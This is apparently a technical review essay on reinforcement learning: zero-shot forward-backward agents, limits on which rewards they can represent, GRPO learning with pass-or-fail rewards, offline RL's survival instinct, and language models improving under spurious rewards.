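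Touati and Ollivier tested their method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in a version of *Ms. Pacman* with pixel input. The *Ms. Pacman* agent had to reach any of 148 positions without being caught by a monster. A version of DQN trained to reach goals failed there until the researchers added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent did reach. With d large enough, the forward-backward agent matched the goal-trained agents in all four environments. Unlike those agents, it could also avoid forbidden positions or go to the nearer of two goals without retraining.

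For *Ms. Pacman*, however, Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the agent's position. This prepared the agent for any reward that depends only on its own position, but not for rewards that depend on where the monsters are. They acknowledge that preparing for all possible rewards may be too general an aim in large environments.

### Rewards that the agent cannot represent

A list as long as the number of state-action pairs is impractical in any large environment. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that no shorter list is exact. In a finite environment, the successor measure of a policy is a square table with a row and a column for each state-action pair, and no row is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying lists of length d can produce at most d independent rows, so d must be at least the number of pairs. That minimum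 is 100 for the five-by-five board without a move limit and 180 million for a game with ten million states and 18 actions. In a continuous environment, no finite d is enough.

If d is smaller, some non-zero reward functions have a task vector of 0, because the terms in the average cancel out. The agent treats such a reward as if it were 0 everywhere. It predicts a Q-value of 0 for every action, so its preparation doesn't help it choose between them. The prediction error can also be arbitrarily large, because multiplying the reward by a thousand makes the true Q-values a thousand times larger but leaves the predictions at 0. The size of the error matters less in practice, because scaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best.

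We can estimate how much of a reward function can be lost using a ring of 1,000 states, where the agent can step either way or stay where it is. Touati and Ollivier expect their networks to learn slow variation first, because it accounts for most of the successor measure. As an idealisation, we assume the agent keeps exactly the 25 slowest waves of any reward function. Each wave has a sine part and a cosine part, so the agent keeps 50 of the 1,000 numbers needed to describe the reward function in full.

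A patternless reward contains all frequencies equally, so it keeps about 5% of its variance. A smooth reward, such as the negative distance to a target state, keeps more than 99.99%, because its variance falls with the fourth power of frequency.

The share of variance is only a rough guide to performance. A reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere also contains all frequencies equally and keeps only 5% of its variance. But the remaining reward is a hump that peaks at the goal and extends about 20 states on each side, so the agent will still go to the right area, although small errors may make it stop short. Touati and Ollivier found this in one of their mazes, where an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal.

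With a patternless reward, the remaining 5% amounts to a map of which regions are slightly better than average. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, an agent that goes to the highest point on this map earns about 0.6 standard deviations more than the average state. The best state on the ring is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so the agent misses most of the available reward.

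### Priors over rewards

An agent doesn't have to keep the slow waves. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, asks which features of a reward the agent should keep in order to do best on average. The answer depends on the prior, the probability distribution from which the rewards come. He considers several:

- A white noise prior draws the reward for each state independently, so a typical reward is patternless.
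- A temporally smooth prior, which he calls a Dirichlet prior, makes a reward less likely the more it changes between successive states in the data.
- A scattered sparse prior picks a few states at random, gives each a random weight and sets all other rewards to 0. With a single state, this is ordinary goal-reaching. As the number of states grows, with suitable rescaling, it turns into white noise.

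Suppose a patient agent can go to any state and stay there, but can keep only one number about the reward. For a white noise prior, the best number is the difference between the rewards in two states, and the agent goes to the better of the two. An average over many states would be less useful because the agent could infer little from it about any one of them. Ollivier finds the same for the smooth prior, except that the two states should be far apart because neighbouring states have similar rewards. For goal-reaching, this feature would be nearly useless because the goal is usually in neither state. A better feature would assign each state a different number, so that the agent could identify the goal from it.

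The result is similar on the ring of 1,000 states when an agent keeps 50 numbers. The table compares an agent that keeps the 25 slowest waves with one that keeps the exact rewards in 50 evenly spaced states. Each agent goes to the state that looks best and stays there.

| Reward function | 25 slowest waves | Exact rewards in 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to a target | Reaches the target | Stops at most 10 states away |
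| 1 in a single state, 0 elsewhere | Reaches the state | Finds the state in 5% of cases |
| Patternless | About 0.6 standard deviations above average | About 2.2 standard deviations above average |

The slow waves are far better for a single goal and far worse for a patternless reward. An agent that can describe rewards with only a limited number of features is therefore better prepared for some rewards than for others, even if it saw no rewards during training, because the choice of features favours certain goals.

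Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors, which his method allows, but he considers it unclear how much this would help. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. He also notes that there is no reason to expect forward-backward representations to be optimal for a known prior, because they are trained to predict where many policies lead rather than to do well on any particular distribution of rewards.

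Many behavioural foundation models learn a list of features for each state, then treat every reward as a weighted sum of those features, with the task vector supplying the weights. If the features were a robot's speed and height, the task vector could represent any trade-off between the two, but not a reward for standing in a particular spot. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* that the range of rewards the features can represent can shrink during training. When a network learned its features by predicting those of the next state, the features of different states became increasingly similar. Adding a term to the training objective that pushes the features to be uncorrelated prevented this.

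### Benchmark results

In forward-backward training, F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. With a fixed policy, each exact update shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, which guarantees convergence. Zheng and colleagues prove that the forward-backward update lacks this property, and it is unknown whether the method always converges. In a test environment with three states and three actions, the method still had noticeable errors after 100,000 updates.

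The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns only the successor measure of the policy that collected the data. Given a reward function, it chooses the actions that look best assuming that policy takes over afterward. In the small test, its errors fell below one in ten million, though it was solving an easier problem. It can fail in the same way as the agent in cell 4 of the corridor, which estimated no benefit from turning back.

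Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods with five others on 46 tasks. In the walker, cheetah and quadruped tasks, simulated bodies stand or move in various ways, and the Jaco tasks use a robot arm. Scores in these four domains are returns. In the remaining domains, a four-legged robot must get through a maze or a robot arm must move objects, and scores are percentage success rates.

| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
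|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB outperformed the original FB in eight of the ten domains. Its average gain is reported as 24% in the abstract but as a factor of 1.4 in the main results, which matches the average of the ten ratios in the table. Much of that gain comes from the quadruped domain. No method was best in every domain, and all of them had low success rates on tasks involving objects.

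Such scores also depend heavily on the implementation. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of about 50% for the original forward-backward method on the single-cube tasks, while Zheng and colleagues report 2%. Because results differ this much between implementations, a gain of 24% or 40% is modest evidence that one method is better than another.

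### Which tasks to practise

During pretraining, the agent practises on rewards it generates by drawing random task vectors. Most methods draw these vectors uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that this wastes most of the practice. The physics of a robot's body limits what it can do, so its possible behaviours differ in relatively few directions. A random task vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to those directions, so it gives almost the same return to every behaviour.

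They prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over random task vectors, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the possible behaviours vary in each direction. If the total variation stays the same, going from 50 dimensions to 1,000 makes the variance 20 times smaller. Typical differences in return become about 4.5 times smaller, and noise in training can easily hide them.

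To fix this, they take the practice tasks from recorded behaviour. They cut random stretches out of the data, add up the discounted features along each stretch and use the direction of the result as a task vector. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw the practice tasks from it. Across three simulated bodies and several ways of learning features, this raised performance by 20% on average and gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Performance dropped sharply beyond about 100 dimensions with uniform sampling, but held up fairly well even at 1,000 with the new tasks. Mixing some uniform tasks back in generally made the agents worse.

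Practising for arbitrary rewards therefore made the agents worse at the test tasks, which were 12 kinds of locomotion: the cheetah walked and ran forwards and backwards, the walker stood, walked, ran and flipped, and the quadruped stood, walked, ran and jumped. An agent that practises on recorded movements has an obvious advantage in such a test. The results don't show whether uniform practice would have prepared the agents better for stranger rewards, and Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours rare in the data may get too little practice.

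### Working out what the reward asks for

An agent may have a suitable policy and still choose the wrong one. It usually finds the task vector by least squares, which makes the weighted sum of features match the reward as closely as possible on average over the stored states. Tu and colleagues point out that when high rewards are rare, the fit depends mainly on the many states with low rewards, so the estimated reward may be wrong in the few states with high rewards.

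Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and then adjusts the task vector so that states with high rewards come out above the rest. A second term keeps the predicted rewards close to those from least squares. They justify this with a bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ (difference in states visited) × (largest error in the reward)

An agent can therefore get the rewards quite wrong and lose nothing, provided it still visits the same states as the best policy.

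On nine sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. It also improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in a standard collection of simulated bodies and on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. It helped most when the task vector was long. The table shows success rates in one maze as the researchers added features without giving the agent more examples of the reward.

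| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

More features made least squares much less reliable here, although Zheng and colleagues' proof might suggest that more features are always better. The agent with 500 features had evidently learned to get through the maze, because it could do so with BLS without any retraining. A behavioural foundation model can therefore score low because the reward was interpreted wrongly, even if the model had the skill the reward required. BLS worked best on sparse rewards when it could move well away from the least-squares answer, and on dense rewards when it stayed close.

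Tu and colleagues also compared BLS with an agent trained specifically to reach goals, using the same type of features. The specialist succeeded in 37.7% of attempts, while the generalist succeeded in 39.1% with BLS and 31.1% with least squares. The specialist was better at some of the manipulation tasks, but on average the generalist with BLS did at least as well, despite being prepared for other rewards too. This is some of the best evidence that one agent can serve many goals, although both agents failed more often than they succeeded.

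### Were any of the test rewards patternless?

The test tasks in these experiments reward the agent for moving in a certain way, holding a posture, reaching a place or arranging objects. Bendib and colleagues say the usual locomotion tasks "are not arbitrary", since they reward behaviour that is plausible for the agent's body. None of the tasks these papers describe has a patternless reward. The benchmarks therefore measure how well one agent can achieve goals that people would think of, which are a tiny and unusually orderly part of all possible rewards.

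A stricter test would divide the states into many small regions, give each a fixed random reward, and compare the prepared agent with a specialist trained on that reward function alone. The calculation for the ring suggests that a prepared agent with 50 features would do badly. But the specialist's network would also have trouble with such a reward function, so the test would show that preparation favours orderly goals only if the prepared agent fell further behind the specialist on random rewards than it does on walking or reaching a goal.

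## Does pretraining make the choice of reward matter less?

The policy that an agent starts from is its base policy. Most agents that learn with PPO or DQN start with a random one. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before reinforcement learning begins, it has already learned to predict tokens in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token answer could be any of 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences, so a random policy would practically never solve a mathematics problem, but a pretrained model may solve it within a few attempts.

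On the five-by-five board, a base policy can make one reward easier to find and another harder. If the agent initially moves up or right with probability 0.45 each, and down or left with probability 0.05 each, it reaches the far corner in 70 × 0.45⁸, or about 12%, of episodes. The random policy gets there once in 936 episodes. If we start the same agent in the top-right corner and put the reward in the bottom-left, its chance is 70 × 0.05⁸, or about once in 366 million episodes. Compared with the random policy, the base policy makes the first reward about 110 times easier to find and the second about 390,000 times harder.

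### Pretrained policies in BRIDGE

Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies on 82 of their 155 problems. For the Atari games, they trained networks to copy recorded human play. For Procgen, they trained a policy with PPO for 25 million steps on 500 other levels. In both cases they added a bonus for varied actions, so that the policy would keep trying all of them. They then recalculated the effective horizon using rollouts from the pretrained policy instead of the random one.

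According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the new effective horizon accurately predicted how the number of steps PPO needed would change. The worst-case bound, S·A·T and the effective planning window leave out the base policy, so they always predict no change. (They said the same of their predictions for reward shaping, though, which were fairly rough.)

The pretraining in this experiment always suited the reward. The human players were presumably trying to score well, and the other Procgen levels used the same scoring. The experiment therefore tests only the favourable case from the board example, not whether the same policies would have helped or hindered PPO with a different reward.

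### When a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal

Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the model's chance of success on a given prompt. The average reward r is then p. Because r is always 0 or 1, r² equals r and also averages p. The variance, which is the average of r² minus the square of the average, is therefore

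p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it shrinks to almost nothing as p approaches 0 or 1.

The variance matters because methods like PPO learn from differences between rewards. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number θ, the log-odds of success, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each attempt pushes θ by its advantage times the slope of its log-probability. For a success, both factors are 1 − p, and for a failure both are −p. The average push is

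p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.001, learning is therefore about 250 times slower than at p = 0.5.

With a limited number of attempts, there is often no push at all. GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, does without a learned value function. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the advantage of each attempt is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

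If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the failures get −0.38 each. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Variance | Mixed groups of eight | Attempts per mixed group |
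|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

Other methods can learn from eight failures, for example by making each wrong answer less likely. But ruling out eight of 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers helps little in finding a right one.

Mixed groups are necessary for GRPO, but they don't guarantee that there is anything to learn. A coin-toss reward, for example, makes 99% of groups mixed. (Some language models improve at mathematics even with random rewards, but not because they have learned the reward.)

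### How many successes are enough?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a success can be before training fails to pick it up. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. In these games a familiar tool usually works, as when a key opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. Under the test's rules, switching tools is the better choice after two failures. The researchers varied how often this switch appeared in the training games, then applied a version of GRPO.

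Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 of the relevant decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when the share was one in 232 or less. Training even reduced the model's already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them.

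The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch; with 35, half did; with 80, nine in ten did. The number of attempts mattered less. When the researchers divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs succeeded, but with groups of 256 only 1 did.

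With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 earlier runs had learned. For a switch ten times rarer, the same calculation gives even odds of learning it at about 40 times the original budget.

The threshold of 35 depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so it won't carry over exactly. As a rough guide, a prompt type with p = 0.001 would need about 4,400 groups of eight, and one with p = 0.000001 would need 4.4 million. A reward takes more samples to learn when the success rate is low, and at some point it takes more than any realistic training run could provide.

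### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives language models abilities they lacked. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on competition mathematics problems it hadn't trained on.

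| Training with GRPO | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues checked by hand that the base model's successes on the hardest problems came mostly from sound reasoning, not lucky guesses. They conclude that this training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger model, raised success at every number of attempts.

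The measurements cover many models and agree well, but they don't fully support the conclusion. A model with success probability p = 0.001 per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so pass@256 can't distinguish a rare ability from an absent one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about new behaviour in pretrained models generally. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that training on a model's own answers can't produce an answer whose initial probability is exactly zero. But language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the limit is the number of attempts.

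A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Most of the training went into problems the model could already solve. Training on these can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

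Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Wrong answers earned −1, and the researchers presumably didn't normalise rewards within groups, since that would have removed the signal. So learning from failures alone can help, at least with a model that already knows a lot of mathematics.

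Other researchers trained for longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These gains don't settle the dispute, because the base model might have solved the same problems with more attempts. ProRL, a related project, addresses the dispute more directly. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the range of problems the model could solve kept growing with prolonged training on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others.

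*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers turned Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle, and training it using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to write fully correct programs, though less than 1% of the time. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps, or about 350,000 attempts, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

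The same pass-or-fail reward became learnable after the warm-up because partial credit had changed the policy that training started from. The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly but complete solutions never appeared. Practising on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the target family, which also involved patterns, while puzzles about binary numbers didn't, although they were about equally hard.

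*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much outside help is needed. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In a second method, the models first learned from a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability, then continued with GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found in a small pilot with a web agent that expert examples raised success by 30 points on tasks where reinforcement learning added nothing.

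Studies of the networks' internals have also had mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. These findings are compatible, because a network can keep its old representation of errors while gaining new features elsewhere. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that representations stay largely unchanged and that models improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems could extend the range of problems a model solves, but the model then forgot how to solve some of the easy ones.

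Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on the base model. If the model produces complete solutions in a feasible number of attempts, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it can carry out each step but rarely combines them, the difficulty is combining them. If it can't carry out the steps, it has to learn them first. This account fits the evidence better than either general claim. It also fits the result for the transformer rewarded for correct answers, which learned parity reliably only after it had mastered the individual steps.

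### Dropping prompts that teach nothing

Because uniform groups waste computation, many developers discard them. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops every prompt on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, DAPO needed about three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms, which suggests that only a sixth to a third of groups were mixed. It had the highest pass@1 of six algorithms on the training problems, at 31.4%. On test problems from the same collection, it came fourth with 26.5%, while the best algorithm scored 28.1%.

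Some stricter filters favour prompts of medium difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compared training sets with the same number of attempts, and medium-difficulty prompts gave the best average results in all three model settings. But such filters also remove the problems from which a model could learn something new. Cai and colleagues therefore look for problems that the model fails 256 times and supply some worked solutions instead of dropping them all.

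Filtering can make objectives look more equally learnable than they are. Suppose 60% of groups are mixed under one reward and 2% under another. After filtering, both runs train on full batches of mixed groups, and they may make similar progress over 200 updates, but the second run needs 30 times as many attempts to fill its batches. If no groups are mixed under a third reward, its first batch never fills, and the developer will probably choose another objective.

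Successful training runs are therefore weak evidence that a model can be trained on any objective. They show that it can learn objectives it already sometimes achieves, or that a developer has made learnable by other means. A fair comparison has to count every attempt, including the discarded ones, and report how many prompts the filter removed.

### Which rewards does pretraining help with?

These results can be read as evidence that pretraining brings competence closer to being goal-agnostic, because a language model can learn many rewards that an untrained network never could. They can also be read as evidence that pretraining makes competence depend on human data, because the model learns only what it had already partly learned from that data.

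Pretraining can make many rewards learnable, but only by making some token sequences more likely and others less likely. Suppose each reward accepts exactly one sequence. The probabilities of all sequences add up to 1, so at most 1,000 sequences can have a probability of 0.001 or more, whatever the base policy. Under the random policy, none do. Real rewards usually accept many sequences, such as every wording of a correct proof, so a good base policy can have at least a 0.001 chance of satisfying each of far more than 1,000 rewards, though it still has to favour some kinds of answer over others.

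The data determine which kinds, but they don't have to come directly from people, and the model can go beyond them. The Procgen policies learned from PPO on other levels, and the Manufactoria language was new. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the hammer for one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other rules. This kind of transfer requires the new task to have something in common with the old ones.

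Nothing a model learns in pretraining transfers to a reward without a pattern. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the cryptographic hash of its prompt and answer (a fixed number that looks random) begins with 20 zeros in binary. Any policy that writes varied answers will succeed about once in a million attempts, however much pretraining it has had. If the hash only has to begin with one zero, half the attempts succeed, and nearly every group of attempts includes both successes and failures. The model could then memorise good answers to particular prompts, but it would do no better on new ones unless it could compute hashes as it wrote.

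Pretraining therefore makes the choice of reward matter less among objectives that resemble the training data, but it can make the choice matter much more when some objectives resemble that data and others don't. On the board, the random policy reaches the two opposite corners equally often, while the base policy that favours up and right reaches one of them 43 million times as often as the other.

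## Can an agent score well without learning its reward?

A base policy that already heads for the top-right corner will score well on the far reward even if it learns nothing in training. Something similar can happen when researchers train an agent on an arbitrary reward and test it on the original one. The agent's behaviour may come from the environment, the data or pretraining, so a good result doesn't by itself show that the agent can cope with any reward.

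In the randomised reward test on CartPole, an agent could score well without learning its reward, because agents were scored on the original reward of 1 per step, not on the altered one they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that any policy that finds a positive reward and collects as much of it as possible will also do well on the original task, because it has to keep the episode going. Suppose the original reward is multiplied by 0.2 when the pole leans left, 0.5 when it is nearly upright and 0.9 when it leans right. An agent that keeps the pole up for 200 steps gets an original score of 200 whether or not it has learned that leaning right gives more reward. Even if all three multipliers are random, at least one is positive with probability 7/8, so most altered rewards still give the agent some reason to keep the pole up.

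### Pessimism and the survival instinct

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out during training. It has no evidence about unrecorded actions, and its network may greatly overestimate their value. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, which means they give low values to actions that lead outside the recorded data.

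In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the reward is wrong. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or with the negated rewards.

The paper illustrates the effect with a small grid where the aghas to reach a key and avoid lava. The true reward is 1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. A recording stops early if the agent touches lava, and otherwise runs until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so these recordings count as having no end. The learning algorithm, PEVI, starts with the lowest possible value for every state and raises its estimates only where the recordings support it. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from each action's estimated value, where n is the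 number of times the action was taken in that state in the recordings.

To see how this works, suppose the agent plans 30 steps ahead, recordings time out after 20 steps, and the algorithm counts −1 for every step after a recording ends. Ignoring the 1/√n penalty, three typical recordings have these totals:

| Recording | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward (average) | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
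| Reaches the key on step 12 and stays | 1 | 0 | 15 | −1 |
| Wanders until the time limit | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Touches lava on step 8 | −23 | −22 | −18 | −21 |

The key is the best option in every column. Under the negated reward, the agent loses 1 for touching it but far more for leaving the recorded data. In the experiment, PEVI learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning, which simply copies the recorded actions, failed.

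Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recorded data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the return under its training reward, subject to the constraint that the agent never leaves the data. This leads to good behaviour if the data have a positive bias, meaning that the policies that solve this constrained problem also do well on the true reward. In the grid, the positive bias comes from a length bias, because longer recordings end closer to the key. Recordings of an expert also have a positive bias, because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. If the data are biased against the designer's goal, even the correct reward may produce the wrong behaviour.

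### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and Decision Transformer predicts actions from a target return instead of explicitly maximising the return. The first experiments used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark. These datasets record three simulated robots, the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah, controlled by policies that range from random to expert. The hopper and the walker have to move forward, and an episode ends when they fall. Longer episodes therefore tend to have higher returns, and in one hopper dataset the return is almost proportional to the length.

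On the datasets with a strong length bias, ATAC and PSPI generally produced good policies from every wrong reward, and in a few cases better ones than from the true reward. ATAC's hopper policies often outperformed both the policy that collected the data and a behaviour-cloned copy of it. But the agents trained on the negated reward had not learned that reward. The return under a negated reward is minus the original return, so an agent that scores higher than the recorded behaviour on the original reward scores lower on the negated one.

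Decision Transformer's results hardly depended on the reward. IQL did well with some wrong rewards, while CQL mostly failed on the walker.

When training the hopper and the walker on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the final step of recordings that ended in a fall, which probably helped the agents score well. If that step had been included, an agent could have learned from the negated reward that falling ends the penalties. Removing it meant that a fall led outside the data, where pessimism discouraged it.

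The other experiments used 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each dataset had 10 recordings of a scripted controller and 100 with random noise added to its actions. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps, while successful ones counted as continuing forever. On new goals, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat behaviour cloning, and they were clearly better at pushing, reaching and inserting a peg. Under the random and negated rewards, the recordings with the highest returns were generally the long, failed ones, so the agents weren't simply imitating those. But behaviour cloning often did better than offline reinforcement learning with the true reward, which makes many of these tasks a poor test of how well an agent uses its reward.

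### Where wrong rewards fail

The half-cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias. Agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour or an imitation of it. On a dataset that mixed mediocre and expert recordings, with scores from 0 to nearly 100, performance got worse the more the training reward differed from the true one. On the expert dataset, however, agents trained on wrong rewards still reached expert level.

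Agents trained on wrong rewards also did worse than those trained on the true reward on the "medium-replay" datasets for the hopper and the walker. These datasets were recorded from many different policies, so there are many ways to stay within the data, and the agent needs the reward to choose between them. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data, which researchers usually prefer, can hurt when the reward is poor.

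They recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as a baseline. From the results, they estimate the positive bias of a dataset as

J* / (J* − J_worst)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest original return among the agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100 and J_worst is 80, the bias is 5. If J_worst is 20, it is 1.25. With ATAC, the bias was infinite for the expert datasets of the hopper and the walker, because even the worst of the three agents reached the estimated optimum. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data, since a less pessimistic algorithm would benefit less from the same recordings.

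### Random and incorrect rewards in language models

Language models can also improve on a task when the reward has nothing to do with it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The base model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
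|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, although a coin toss contains nothing to learn. Rewarding them at random with a probability of 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 also produced gains. A reward that was always 0 changed nothing.

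The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the incorrect reward, but smaller models were less likely to benefit from random ones. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewards that didn't use the correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

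Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of the base model's answers already contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. (A table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. At unchanged accuracies, this increase would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, nearly half of the observed gain.

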